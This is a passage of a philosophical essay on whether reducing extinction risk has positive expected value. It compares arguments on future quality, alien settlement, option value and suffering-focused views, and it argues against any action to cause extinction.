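Most work on preventing extinction assumes that expected quality is positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue for this in detail in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They first extrapolate from the present and find that the answer depends on how much animals count. In their model, the future is positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, and negative if they use the square root. If a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect, taking square roots raises the insect's relative weight from a millionth to a thousandth, and insects vastly outnumber people.

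Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument on what future people will want. Our descendants may share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or they may care about things we consider neutral, but they are much less likely to value exactly what we would hate. Future people with powerful technology will therefore probably use more resources to create good things than bad ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that harmful side effects could outweigh this, as happens in factory farming, and that the future might still be negative on strongly suffering-focused views.

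Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied that reducing extinction risk could instead be negative in expectation. One reason it might be is that good intentions may not be enough if goodness is complex and badness is simple. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy 2022) includes this possibility in a long list of arguments on both sides. Suppose a future is worth 1 only if five independent things go right, each with an even chance, and is otherwise worth −0.05 because of the suffering it contains. It succeeds 1 time in 32, so its expected value is 0.031 − 0.048, or about −0.017. The future is bad on average even though nobody in this example wants suffering, because people usually fail to get all five things right and cause some harm when they fail. But the result would be positive if failed futures were worth −0.03, so the argument depends on how much suffering they contain.

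Jacy scored the strength of each argument, then combined these scores, or other people's, in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. These percentages show how the total changes with the scores and the method of combining them, so they are not probabilities of good and bad futures. In a 2025 *Discussion Thread* on whether to prioritise survival or quality, another participant judged the future positive, but not robustly.

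In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that we may know nothing about whether the distant future will be good. Experts' political forecasts become little better than chance after about five years, while arguments for preventing extinction often depend on lives being good for hundreds of millions of years. If every possible utopia is matched by an equally likely dystopia, the future's expected value is zero, and preventing extinction matters mainly because it would save people alive now.

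Kruus recalculates an earlier cost estimate for a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. The original estimate was as low as 12.5 cents per year of life saved on the most favourable assumptions. Kruus counts only the present population and reports $32 to $126, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. However, he seems to have used the 99 per cent of the risk that remains instead of the 1 per cent that the programme removes. Using the 1 per cent gives $3,125 to $12,500, which strengthens his conclusion.

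However, even a slight departure from complete ignorance can change the result greatly. Kruus calculates that if 10¹⁸ people will live, a 50.01 per cent chance of a good future gives it an expected value of 10¹⁴ good lives. By the same reasoning, a 49.99 per cent chance makes it about as bad as 10¹⁴ bad lives. Our evidence seems unlikely to balance this exactly. Even if it did, the expected value would be negative if suffering counts for more than happiness, so an expected value of zero also requires the moral assumption that they count equally.

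### Who else might settle space

If humanity died out, another civilisation might eventually use the resources that we would have used. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think our considered values probably have more in common with our descendants' values than with those of aliens. This gives people who expect a bad human future a reason to prefer it to human extinction. The strength of that reason depends on how much of our share others would take. If they would settle a quarter of it, their settlement would have to be more than four times as bad as ours, for the same amount of resources, for our extinction to make things worse.

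A model in *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) puts the share much higher, at 84 per cent. Others would then have to be only 1.2 times as bad. But a later post in the series, *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, guesses that other civilisations would produce 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit of resources as humanity. Together, these figures imply that if humanity died out, others would replace about 80 to 83 per cent of whatever value we would have created. An optimist would then expect extinction to remove only about a fifth of the future's value, and a pessimist would expect it to remove only about a fifth of the future's badness.

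These figures are very uncertain. The guess of 95 to 99 per cent comes largely from not knowing how civilisations differ, rather than from evidence that they are alike. Riché also notes that the 84 per cent depends on evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for as well as what it causes. Under the more familiar causal decision theory, this reduction in the importance of preventing extinction does not apply.

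### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Someone unsure whether the future will be good might want humanity to survive so that wiser people can decide later what to do. Those people could refuse to settle space if they concluded that it would do more harm than good, whereas extinction is irreversible. If the future has an even chance of being worth 1 or −1, its expected value is 0. If our descendants stopped every bad future before it began, the expected value would rise to 0.5.

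However, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* points out that the worst futures are unlikely to have careful, unselfish people in charge. If people could stop only one bad future in ten, the expected value would be 0.05. Brauner and Grosse-Holz get a similar figure, 0.07, in a model where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9. In a passage quoted in the same post, Anthony DiGiovanni adds that civilisations spread across space might be too far apart to coordinate, even if most of them wanted to stop. These problems are a good reason to try to prevent terrible futures now, but they do not make the option worthless. People who survive may also learn something that changes how we should compare futures.

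### Views that favour extinction

Some views rank an empty future above most realistic ones. These include minimalist views, views that give absolute priority to extreme suffering, and views that limit how good a future can be but not how bad. Many people consider this reason enough to reject them. Their defenders can dispute the ranking, or accept it but deny that anyone should try to cause extinction.

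The ranking may change if aliens would settle space in our place and do worse, or if the view counts other bads besides suffering. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* notes that even if creating happy people has no value, extinction would mean billions of premature deaths. But someone who counts only suffering and thinks that we are alone must still say that painless extinction would be better than a future with a serious risk of torment.

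The case against acting on that ranking is much stronger. A value function compares outcomes and doesn't make killing permissible. Violence would breach the rights of people who want to live, and a failed attempt could leave a poorer, more hostile world in which terrible futures were more likely. Violence would also destroy the cooperation that efforts to prevent suffering depend on. *The option value argument* explicitly argues for improving the future in which humanity survives, not for increasing extinction risk.

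Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, because almost nobody can be certain that extreme suffering outweighs everything else, and extinction would leave no chance to correct a mistake. But optimists who think happiness and suffering count equally should also give some weight to the possibility that suffering counts for more, which makes a future with a great deal of both look less attractive.

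### Where the models agree and conflict

Preventing the worst futures is valuable on nearly every view. The next table uses the earlier scores to compare three improvements. Each number is the difference in value between two outcomes, so shifting one percentage point of probability from the first outcome to the second is worth a hundredth of that number.

| Improvement | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
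|---|---|---|---|
| From the worst future to common-sense utopia | 1.0001 | 1.8 | 10,000.8 |
| From extinction to common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| From common-sense utopia to the best future | 0.9999 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Preventing the worst future ranks first in every column, though with no limits its lead over turning a good future into the best one is very small. The table assumes that a change of one percentage point is equally hard to achieve for every project. If the worst futures are very unlikely or very hard to prevent, another project could do more good.

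Some projects help with several of these aims. Althaus expects international cooperation to reduce the risks of both extinction and vast suffering, but doubts that any one project could be the best way to reduce both. Lukas Gloor, quoted in *The option value argument*, considers work on AI policy and alignment especially robust for people who are unsure how much suffering counts. Jacy's list of promising work also includes research on digital minds and efforts to extend moral concern to more beings.

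People with different exchange rates can also compromise over how a civilisation uses its resources. Suppose the civilisation in the running example produces ten fewer units of goods and uses the freed resources for safeguards, which cut its bads from ten units to one. At an exchange rate of 1, its value falls slightly, from 990 to 989. At a rate of 100, it rises from 0 to 890. Someone with the first rate therefore gives up very little by agreeing to safeguards that matter greatly to someone with the second.

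Such compromises are harder to reach over how far humanity should spread. On views that set no upper limit on how good the future can be, a mostly-great future requires using nearly all the resources we could reach. Forethought notes that on some suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the accessible universe as a permanent nature reserve. People could divide the galaxies, but each side would lose much of what it cares about.

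There is even less room for compromise over projects that affect only whether humanity survives, such as a defence against an asteroid that would otherwise kill everyone. Such a defence would not improve the lives of future beings. Its effects on the future have positive expected value if N is lower than E, and negative expected value if N is higher. The lives it would save today are a strong reason to build it anyway, but they don't settle the disagreement about the future it would make possible.
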